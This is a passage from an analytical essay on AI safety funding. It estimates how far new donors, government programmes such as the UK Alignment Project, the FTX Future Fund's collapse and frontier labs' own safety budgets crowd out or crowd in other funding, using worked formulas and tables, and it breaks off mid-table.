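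These figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds another grantmaker. Longview mostly advises other donors, and its 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and some of it goes to causes other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation is only partly an outside funder, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints the company's board.

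Governments give much less in grants, although they also employ researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The project of that name, which gives grants for alignment research, had £27 million from all its partners combined, or 3 to 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

### Money spent, committed and pledged

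A commitment is a promise that a funder may pay out over several years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Epoch receives equal instalments, its grant will pay for about $23 million of work a year, but the full $68 million counts as a commitment in the first year. A fast-growing funder therefore commits much more each year than its grantees spend.

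Totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its spending on technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025, less than half of the $351 million for the wider portfolio. The bulletin's $400 million covers public grants from two of its funds. Critics of AI safety philanthropy often add up many years of grants and include policy groups, journalism and student clubs, while funders tend to report one year and one programme. Both methods can produce accurate but very different figures. For example, Coefficient Giving will have committed over $1.5 billion from 2024 to 2026, but it spent $157 million on technical research in 2025.

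The same problem affects comparisons between fields. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for climate change, about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was around 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, roughly three to four times the $168 million Coefficient Giving reports for its own portfolio that year. The wider total presumably includes policy and other work, so dividing $168 million by it would give a misleading share.

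The gap between promised and spent money is widest for the new fortunes from AI companies. The Anthropic figures in the table use the closing share price on November 23, 2026, a few days after the company went public.

| Source | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's assets | $167 billion (end of 2025) | Gave $41 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Holds the shares, but has no timetable for giving |
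| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | $70 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give most shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding, and shares locked for up to a year |

The OpenAI figures come from a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. In December 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. These sums cover all its causes, not only AI safety. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* describes four programmes, including disease research and support for communities. The safety of AI models is one of three priorities in the "AI resilience" programme, alongside biosecurity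 and the effects of AI on children.

Anthropic's money may not go to outside safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep its safety research in-house and use the new fund for other kinds of giving. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship at nonprofits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, none of it for outside safety research. Anthropic's founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients of their own gifts.

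Even one percent of the three Anthropic sums combined would be $2.6 billion, more than the $1.8 billion that all the funders in the bulletin expected to give in 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

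### Why crowding out could be strong

AI safety's main funders resemble the donors in the neutrality theorem, who cut their gifts dollar for dollar, more closely than ordinary charity donors do. They employ full-time staff to study the field, often support the same groups and can see many of one another's grants online. Coefficient Giving also advises over 20 individual donors and points them towards other funds. Such funders have little need to treat someone else's grant as a sign of quality.

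Coefficient Giving describes its method in a way that comes close to describing crowding out. According to Berger's letter, Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that one more dollar does about the same good in any of its funds. Suppose a research group can use $5 million very well and another $5 million moderately well. If a new donor provides the first $5 million, the next dollar to the group does less good than before. A funder that equalises returns will then give the group less and move the money to where it does more good.

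That use may be outside AI safety. In November 2026 Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving committed a further $3.5 billion to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Nothing suggests that this money came from the AI safety budget, but the commitment shows that the largest funder, unlike a donor who cares only about AI, can send billions to another cause.

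However, the small number of funders could weaken crowding out. If Coefficient Giving is the only funder that reacts to a new donor, the response might be closer to the −0.5 in the shelter example with one existing donor than to the −0.9 with nine. Both figures depend on preferences invented for the example.

### Why it could be weak

Funders who know the same facts may still have different priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Macroscopic Ventures is interested in the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academics. If Macroscopic funds an AI welfare project that no other funder would have supported, it displaces no other funding.

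Good Ventures also stays out of some areas. Coefficient Giving gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but do not suit the foundation. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds political campaigns, to which foundations cannot contribute, and most "agent foundations" research, a theoretical field that Coefficient Giving considers below its standard. The post also lists think tanks outside the United States that do not want to appear to be under American influence.

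Grantees sometimes limit how much they take from one source, which can lead a large donor to give more when others give. Suppose a policy group will accept at most half of its budget from Good Ventures, which is willing to give more. Each dollar from another donor then allows Good Ventures to add a dollar, a response of +1 at that group. If the limit is a share *s* of the budget, each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to add *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. A limit of one third gives a response of +0.5, and a limit of 80 percent gives +4. Coefficient Giving describes such "implicit matches" of about one to one, and has occasionally offered formal ones.

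The response for the field as a whole is less than +1 if Good Ventures takes the matching dollar from another AI safety group. It would be +1 only if that dollar would otherwise have gone to another cause or been saved.

Technical groups want several funders too. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, raised more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by AI companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says that having several funders helps the organization stay independent and survive changes in funding. Its fundraising is compatible with either crowding in or crowding out, because the announcement does not show what each funder would have given if the others had refused.

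A funder that is short of staff may also leave good groups underfunded even though it has the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a Coefficient Giving staff member in May 2026, says that each new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Another donor can therefore pay for work that would otherwise have had to wait.

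A reader of that post objected that five well-known groups could each use another $10 million. The author declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons for such funding gaps, each implying a different amount of displacement.

| Why a good group still needs money | Likely effect of an outside gift on Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders | None, or an increase through implicit matching |
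| It could use more, but not well enough to meet the standard | None |
| Its needs grew soon after its last grant | Some reduction at the next review |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a larger grant | Possibly a large reduction, but later |

The last two cases are the risky ones for a donor. The group is short of money when it receives the gift, and the displacement appears only when its next grant is smaller. A study covering only the year of the gift would miss this displacement.

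Funders also respond to money that has not yet arrived, which further complicates the timing. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well. This looks like crowding in during 2026. But if Good Ventures means to spend a fixed fortune eventually, the new donors would have changed when it gives and not how much, because a dollar it gives in 2026 is no longer available in 2030.

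### What a displaced gift is worth

Because displaced money usually goes to another use, a donor loses less from crowding out than the response alone suggests. A simple formula gives the value of a gift after other funders have reacted:

**value = *G*[(1 − *d*) + *dk*]**

Here *G* is the gift and *d* is the share of it that other funders withdraw, so the response at the recipient is −*d*. *k* is the value of each withdrawn dollar in its next use, relative to a dollar spent on the project the donor chose. The first term in the brackets is the money the project gains, and the second is the good that the withdrawn money does elsewhere.

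Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a research institute, and another funder responds by withdrawing $5 million and spending it on work that is 80 percent as valuable per dollar. The institute gains a net $5 million, and the withdrawn $5 million does as much good as $4 million at the institute, so the gift is worth $9 million in total.

| Share displaced (*d*) | Next use worth 0.2 (*k*) | Next use worth 0.8 (*k*) |
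|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.5 | $6 million | $9 million |
| 1 | $2 million | $8 million |

A gift loses most of its value only if displacement is high and the next use of the displaced money is poor. Even complete crowding out reduces the gift's value by only a fifth if that next use is 80 percent as good as the donor's project. *k* can also exceed 1, because the other funder may find something better than the donor's project, and the donor then gains from the displacement.

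The funders' own statements give some idea of *k*. If a funder has equalised its marginal returns, its next use for the money should be almost as good as its last grant to the institute. But *k* could be low if donors instead displace one of the funder's best grants, since Coefficient Giving says that many of its own best grants were far better than its marginal ones.

Delay also lowers *k*. If money sits in an account for a year because nobody has time to spend it, and each year's delay reduces its value by 20 percent, *k* is 0.8 even if the eventual grant is equally good. Coefficient Giving thinks that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow. If so, a year's delay could reduce the money's value by much more than 20 percent.

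If a new donor investigates a group independently before funding it, Coefficient Giving saves staff time as well as money, and its staff can find another use for the money sooner. If the donor relies on Coefficient Giving's investigation, the staff save no time, and the released money may add to funds they already struggle to spend.

Finally, *k* depends on what the donor values. If the released money buys malaria treatments, a donor who cares equally about malaria and AI safety may lose little, while a donor who cares only about AI safety would count that money as worth nothing.

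### Grants two to five times as good

Coefficient Giving says it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that it believes are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". If this is right, $10 million from an outside donor could do as much good as an extra $20 million to $50 million from Good Ventures.

The statement compares the formula's two extremes. If an outside donor pays for something Good Ventures would have funded in full, and Good Ventures moves the freed money to its marginal AI safety grants, the donor achieves only what those marginal grants achieve. The recommended grants are supposed to achieve two to five times as much because Good Ventures would not have made them.

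If a large donor would have paid for part of these grants anyway, their advantage over marginal grants shrinks. Suppose half of a gift only frees the large donor's money for marginal grants. Giving to a grant five times as good as the marginal one is then worth (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1), or 3 times as much as giving to the marginal grant. For a grant twice as good, the figure is 1.5, so the range of 2 to 5 becomes 1.5 to 3.

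Coefficient Giving offers four reasons for its estimate, and they support it to different degrees.

Good Ventures' refusal to fund some promising groups is the strongest reason to expect little crowding out. If the foundation avoids a group for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, the group may have much better uses for money than the foundation's marginal grantee, and donations to it should displace almost no other funding.

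Grantees' wish for several funders is a weaker reason to give to them than it sounds. Suppose a group does *v* times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, and each outside dollar brings a matching dollar from Good Ventures. The two dollars do 2*v* of good, but Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant worth 1, so the net value is 2*v* − 1. If the group is only as good as the marginal grantee, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. For an outside dollar to do twice as much good as a marginal grant dollar, the group must be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grantee, and for five times as much, it must be 3 times as good. Matching adds value only if the group is better than the marginal grantee or the matching dollar would otherwise have gone unspent.

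New funders can also correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. For example, Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more useful. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller multi-donor fund, was already supporting such research. Coefficient Giving then raised its own technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The smaller fund's grants evidently did not stop Coefficient Giving from expanding its own, though improvements in AI probably drove both.

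The last reason, that AI safety as a whole receives too little money, may be true, but it cannot explain the multiple, because Good Ventures' marginal grants go to the same field.

The organisation behind the estimate is trying to recruit donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and it does not publish the calculation. The estimate also covers selected recommendations, so it doesn't show what a donor would achieve by choosing groups without advice. But the organisation describes its main client's marginal grants as several times worse than what others could fund, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to flatter its own work.

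The figure dates from October 2025 and may have changed. Good Ventures has greatly increased its giving since then, which could have lowered the quality of its marginal grants and so raised the multiple. But Longview and others have grown too, and may already have funded the best of the grants that Good Ventures left to them, which would lower it. A multiple of around 2 seems plausible for a group that Good Ventures clearly avoids, but there is no comparable reason to expect one for a large group that it already supports generously.

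### The UK Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, including work by economists at Yale and MIT on incentives for AI systems.

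The funding figures for the British government's alignment research programme do not establish that public money crowded in other funding. Partners added £12 million to the first £15 million, but the ratio of the two, 0.8, is not a reliable estimate of their response to government funding. The first £15 million already included money from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies, so it does not measure what the government contributed. More importantly, the £12 million is what the partners paid into the programme, and estimating their response requires knowing how much more they spent on alignment research than they would have without it.

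The next table gives the response to the first £15 million under different assumptions about the added money.

| What the new partners would have done without the programme | Response |
|---|---|
| Spent none of the £12 million on alignment research | +0.80 |
| Spent everything except OpenAI's £5.6 million on it | +0.37 |
| Spent all £12 million on it elsewhere | 0 |

The last case is quite possible for some partners. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which joined in February, exists to fund AI safety work and would probably have spent its contribution on other AI safety projects. Its money could therefore greatly increase the programme's budget without increasing the field's total funding.

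OpenAI's contribution is harder to judge. Mia Glaese, a vice president at the company, says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the money "complements our internal alignment work", which describes the company's intention but not what it would have spent otherwise. If the £5.6 million came from OpenAI's budget for external grants, total funding for outside research did not rise. If it came from its internal safety budget, total safety spending stayed the same but independent researchers received a larger share.

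Partners' contributions to a programme run by AISI are not evidence of crowding out. AISI finds the projects and expert reviewers assess them, which may persuade a company to pay for research that it would not have organised itself. Sharing the search and review could be valuable even if each partner's total spending stays the same.

AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, so about 41 came close. Researchers could follow these 41, as the British lottery study followed its losing charities, to see how many found money elsewhere. If half soon raised the same amounts, for example, the grants to the winners probably displaced other funding worth about half their value. The comparison would still need care, since the weakest of the 41 may have been much worse than the winners.

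In February the government said that a second funding round would open in the summer. AISI later wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This could be crowding out, if the government thought that private funders were now supporting alignment research sufficiently. It could equally reflect a change in AISI's priorities or a shortage of staff.

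### The joint programme with the National Science Foundation

The same question arises when a private foundation adds money to a government programme. In 2023, NSF and Open Philanthropy launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for academic research on machine learning safety with a planned budget of about $20 million. Universities applied as they would for any federal grant, and NSF reviewed the proposals.

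Suppose a foundation adds $1 million to a programme of this kind. NSF may keep its own contribution as planned, a response of 0. It may instead move $1 million of its own money to another field of computer science, a response of −1. Or it may create a programme it would not otherwise have run, in which case each private dollar could bring in more than a dollar of public money. The joint budget would look the same in all three cases.

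To distinguish them, one would need to know NSF's plans for safety research before the foundation made its offer, and its spending on related topics afterwards. A written agreement that NSF would pay only if the foundation did would also help, but it would not be conclusive, because NSF could sign it and still reduce other safety grants.

Prestige could also have an effect that does not appear in either budget. Gannaway and colleagues found that a university's private donors responded to NSF grants but not to other federal research money. If NSF funding made AI safety more respectable in computer science departments, universities and other agencies might have spent more on it later. A signal from a well-known public agency could matter to people outside the field in a way that it does not to AI safety specialists.

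### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 tested whether AI safety funders replace one another's money, as the later foreign-aid freeze did for charities. The fund drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that month. The fund had launched in February and had committed roughly $130 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes by the middle of the year. Its staff resigned when FTX failed, and many grantees lost money they had expected.

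Suppose the fund would have given AI safety groups $50 million the following year, and other donors gave $20 million more to help them. The response would be −0.4, and the groups would have lost $30 million overall.

Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, first responded by pausing most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks, including AI, while it reconsidered how good a grant had to be. It later resumed with a higher standard. It also invited applications from groups that the collapse had harmed, so it replaced some of the lost money.

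If the gap left by a departing funder remained largely open, we would expect the remaining funders to raise their standards. Suppose two funders could each support 50 good projects, and one closed. If the other still had money for only 50, it would face 100 requests and choose the best. Some projects that had lost their funder would get money, but only by displacing projects that the surviving funder would otherwise have supported. Those grantees' records would show that their lost funding had been replaced, even though total funding had fallen by the full amount the closed funder used to provide.

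Too much else changed at the same time to estimate how much of FTX's funding other donors replaced. Meta's share price fell by nearly two thirds in 2022, which reduced the fortune behind Good Ventures, and a fall in cryptocurrency prices had left other donors poorer. These losses would have reduced giving even if FTX had survived, so they make the replacement look smaller than it was.

Bankman-Fried had been one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, the movement behind much of AI safety philanthropy. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that the scandal hurt the movement's reputation. This may have kept some donors away from the field. Grantees that had already been paid could not safely spend all the money, because the bankruptcy estate might demand it back.

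OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month the Future Fund collapsed, and public interest in AI risk grew rapidly afterwards. Some donors who began funding AI safety in 2023 would have done so even if the Future Fund had still been giving, so counting all the new donors' gifts as replacements for its grants would overstate the response to its collapse.

The episode is still some evidence against complete crowding out. If other funders had been holding back a dollar for every dollar the Future Fund gave, they should have had plenty of money ready when it collapsed, and the largest of them would have had less reason to pause. But the episode is little guide to how they respond to a new donor in a good year, because a funder that cannot easily fill a gap after its own assets have fallen could still easily withdraw from a grant that someone else has offered to pay for.

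The head of an animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Having several funders offers less protection if their wealth rises and falls together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI companies, as are the OpenAI Foundation and the staff of the labs. Suppose a group gets half of its budget from a donor with Anthropic shares and half from one with OpenAI shares. If AI share prices fell by 80 percent, both donors might cut their gifts at once, and neither could replace the money lost from the other.

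Chen asked several people familiar with the field how likely a fall of that size was within two years. One quoted a 10 percent estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI companies had faltered.

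## Frontier labs and outside AI safety research

Frontier labs fund their own safety research, so a foundation that funds similar work might lead them to spend less. It might also lead them to spend more, by giving their researchers results to build on. There seems to be no published estimate of either effect. Both would be hard to estimate because there are only a handful of labs, they do not regularly report what they spend on safety, and their budgets change quickly.

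The next best approach is to consider what a lab stands to gain from the research and how other companies responded in similar cases. On that basis, outside funding probably displaces some lab work that improves products, attracts some lab spending to research labs can build on, and leaves their spending on independent testing roughly unchanged.

### Staff, computing and grants

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated how many people work on safety at the leading labs. *Safety's rounding error*, by Mentat, gives her count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI.

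The labs disclose less about their safety staffing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, asked them how many technical staff worked on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, while the Chinese lab Z.ai answered "10+". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field, inside and outside the labs, has about 600 full-time technical staff, twice as many as in 2022. The counts differ in date and definition, but they suggest that the labs employ a large share of the field's technical staff.

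Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power that went into its AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). It cautions that this share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)).

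Even a small share of a lab's computing budget may be a lot of money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research and development, and 6 percent of that half went to safety, Anthropic's safety computing would cost about $1.2 billion a year. If only a quarter went to research and development, with the same 6 percent for safety, it would cost about $600 million. For comparison, the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give a total of about $1.8 billion in 2026.

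Labs give much smaller amounts to outsiders. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found at five of them.

| Lab | Grants and credits | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually $1,000 in model credits per researcher | Four-month funded fellowships, mentoring |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, up to $1,000 in credits per researcher | Mentoring |
| Google DeepMind | $5 million to $15 million a year | Mentoring, possible access to models |
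| Meta | None found | Early model access for outside testers |
| xAI | None found | None found |

The Google DeepMind figure comes from a third-party website and may be unreliable. OpenAI also has a $2 million grant programme for research on AI and mental health, which only some people would count as safety research.

### Why safety spending is hard to define

A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and easier to sell. In its survey, the institute therefore asks labs to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters that block dangerous requests, from longer-term research, such as interpretability (the study of how models produce their outputs). The people Z.ai reported in its answer work on product safety.

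The definition of safety spending can change a lab's measured response to outside funding. Suppose outside funders add $10 million to long-term alignment research, and a lab responds by moving $5 million of its own money from that research to filters. The response is −0.5 if only long-term research counts as safety spending, but 0 if filters count too.

Labs' safety publications are easier to count than their spending, but the counts are no easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute lists technical papers and other outputs relevant to extreme risks. Anthropic's total rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9 and Google DeepMind's from 11 to 9. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled over the same period. All three labs had many other reasons to change what they published, so these figures are not good evidence that outside money attracted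 research at Anthropic or displaced it at the other two.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is less favorable to Anthropic. It used an AI model to classify the labs' publications by their titles and found that safety research made up a falling share of Anthropic's. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that the count left out. Another noted that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the safety share of published work is weak evidence of the safety share of all work.

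### How a lab's own interest affects its response

It helps to sort safety research by what the lab gets out of it.

| Research | Closest earlier case | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Work the lab would do anyway | Small-business grants to established firms | Negative |
| Work the lab can use but would not start | Public biomedical science | Zero to moderately positive |
| Testing that could delay a release | Open, federally funded university research | Near zero |

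Labs would pay for reliability and misuse filters even if no foundation cared about AI risk. Z.ai has staff working on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), although the institute found no safety papers or outside grants from the company. If an outside group released an equally good filter, Z.ai could move some of these staff to other projects.

The established firms in Wallsten's study cut their own research spending by about a dollar for each dollar they received. Outside funding should usually displace less research at AI labs, because those firms received the money themselves, whereas a lab saves money only if outsiders produce something it can use. A filter, for example, has to work with the lab's own models and products.

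When outsiders do succeed, however, labs could cut their spending by more than $1 for each outside dollar (a response below −1), because labs pay more for the same work. If a nonprofit researcher paid $150,000 replaces a year's work by a lab employee paid $450,000, the lab saves $3 for each outside dollar, a response of −3, even though only one year of work has been replaced.

Labs can also build on outside research that they might not have started themselves. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, proposed a scale for how much of a task AI performs, from no involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic adopted this scale to track the automation of its own research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks, grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, and had Claude investigate how much of the work AI was doing. Outside research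 was followed by additional work at a lab, much as publicly funded discoveries lead to drug development. But Anthropic might have invented its own scale without Epoch's, so this may not be true crowding in.

The working figure of about +1 for drug companies is probably too high for this kind of research. Labs have the staff to understand outside results, which was one of the conditions for crowding in. But a drug company can patent what it develops from a public discovery, while a lab may be unable to stop rivals from using the same published safety method. Customers also have little reason to pay for lower risks to everyone else, though they will pay for a more reliable model.

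Independent testing is different because it can reveal problems that delay a release or embarrass the company. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

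This resembles the university research that Babina and colleagues studied, where company money replaced some federal money but often came with limits on publication. A lab can hire more testers, but they would not be independent of the lab, so outside funding for independent tests has little equivalent lab spending to displace.

Outside testing may raise a lab's costs slightly, since testers need computing, access and help from staff. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A lab could instead do less testing of its own because outsiders are checking its models. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

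Some funders already choose projects with this division of labour in mind. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, acknowledges that AI companies invest heavily in model safety but argues that the field also needs independent institutions to evaluate it. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants at the time, though model safety is only one of the programme's priorities.

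### Where the lab's savings go

When one foundation displaces another's grant, the second foundation usually gives the money to another good cause. But when outside funding saves a lab money on safety, the lab may spend it on making its models more capable, which many safety funders would consider harmful. In the earlier formula for the value of a displaced gift, *k*, the value of each withdrawn dollar in its next use, could therefore be negative.

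Suppose a $10 million grant leads a lab to cut its safety spending by $5 million. If the lab uses the savings to serve more customers, and the funder puts no value on that, *k* is 0 and the grant is worth $5 million. If the lab spends the savings on capability research, and the funder thinks each dollar of that does half as much harm as a safety dollar does good, *k* is −0.5 and the grant is worth $2.5 million; if the funder thinks the harm equals the good, *k* is −1 and the grant is worth nothing.

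Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a similar choice. A lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and must decide which of the other two to take computing from when safety research needs more. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not affect when they arrive. By the same reasoning, a lab would speed up new capabilities if it moved computing from safety to capability research.

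In Gan's baseline, however, losing the safety research would matter much more than this speed-up. Shifting computing from customers to safety, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Also cutting capability research, even under the best rule, lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, including the 75 percent starting point, so they do not estimate what any lab's spending achieves.

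### When outsiders build on a company's research

A foundation can also fund outsiders to continue work that a lab has already published. Shvadron's *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examines what companies gain from such follow-on research, using scientific papers by publicly traded American companies from 1990 to 2012. Companies whose papers attracted more of it later invested more in science, had better patenting results and kept more of their researchers.

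Promising discoveries attract both outside scientists and company money, so Shvadron needed an instrument. Journals group papers into issues more or less by chance, and a paper gets more attention when it appears alongside papers by famous authors. Shvadron used the prominence of the two best-known other authors in each issue to predict how much follow-on research a company's paper would attract. The extra attention might also impress the company's managers directly, in which case the method would wrongly attribute some of that effect to the follow-on research.

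One IBM discovery shows how large the gains might be. In 1986 two of the company's researchers discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and researchers outside IBM cited their paper in 6,166 publications. Sixteen IBM patents, worth an estimated $146 million, cited the original paper. Another 563, worth about $1.9 billion, cited follow-on research instead. The example is exceptional, and IBM might have obtained some of the 563 patents anyway. More typically, a company's own patents cited 7 percent of its papers directly and cited outside research that built on another 33 percent.

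Follow-on research by outsiders can help a company even if the company never uses the results. Managers often cannot tell which of their scientists' projects are worth expanding, and outside interest gives them evidence. Shvadron cites a former employee of Google Brain, an AI research group, who wrote that Google had for a time linked promotions to outside recognition. If labs still work this way, grants for outsiders to build on a lab's safety research could help its safety team argue for a larger budget.

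The benefits were larger in new fields, which fits AI safety. They were also larger where companies owned relevant patents, which may not be the case in AI safety. The study measures follow-on research by citations, so it does not estimate the response per dollar. It is better evidence that outside research can increase a company's own research than of how much research a lab would add.

### Large budgets and misleading elasticities

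The studies of defence research found elasticities of up to about 0.5, mostly in places where governments paid for a substantial part of company research. The table applies that figure to AI, using annual spending and the $1.8 billion that outside safety funders expected to give in 2026. It uses an assumed cost of $500,000 for each of the 373 safety staff.

| Lab spending counted | Amount | Lab dollars per outside dollar | Implied response |
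|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four labs | $0.19 billion | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| Anthropic's safety computing | $1.2 billion | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| All of Anthropic's computing | $40 billion | 22 | +11 |

The implied response ranges from almost nothing to $11 because the elasticity is applied to very different amounts. For a single programme, the result is absurd. The Alignment Project has £27 million, or about $36 million. Suppose it spent this in one year, and the elasticity of Anthropic's computing budget with respect to the programme's spending were 0.5. If the programme spent 1 percent more, about $360,000, Anthropic would spend an extra $200 million on computing, or more than $550 for each extra dollar the programme spent.

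A negative elasticity would be just as misleading. An elasticity of −0.5 would imply that Anthropic would cut $200 million because outsiders had spent another $360,000. For a small outside programme, it makes more sense to estimate how much work its results would save the lab, or what new work they would make worthwhile, and then price that work.

The same table also suggests that labs' safety payroll may be smaller than the outside field's yearly funding, although their total budgets are far larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's available money at $131 billion. Outside money could therefore noticeably affect the market for safety researchers, even though it is trivial compared with what labs spend on chips.

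Crowding out would still be hard to see in a lab's accounts. If Anthropic's computing costs grow fourfold each year from an annual rate of $40 billion, that rate rises by about $150 million a day at first. A $10 million cut in safety spending would be too small to notice against that growth unless the lab reported safety spending separately.

### Budgets that change within months

Frontier labs can change course in days, whereas companies in the defence studies responded over one to five years, and Toole found that drug companies took up to eight years to respond fully to basic research. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to meet safety standards. Anthropic also began a trial in which it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to improve later models.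 OpenAI proposed its own safety rules for the industry within hours.

The report doesn't link these decisions to outside research, so they are evidence only of the labs' speed. Speed could make displacement less likely. Outside research can take years to produce results, and a lab that plans in months will not wait that long to work on a problem just because outsiders have promised to study it. But a lab can also drop its own project as soon as a usable result appears.

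Labs can also drop commitments quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if risks became too high. A lab that expands its safety work after an outside grant may likewise cut that work a few months later, so a study would have to track spending beyond the lab's first response.

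### Competing for the same researchers

Outside funders and labs also compete for staff. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, said that employees who left for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had tripled or quadrupled their pay (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025)). EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million.

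The table shows how much research time $1 million buys at different rates of pay, starting from an assumed $150,000 and leaving out computing and overheads.

| Yearly pay | Researcher-years per $1 million |
|---|---|
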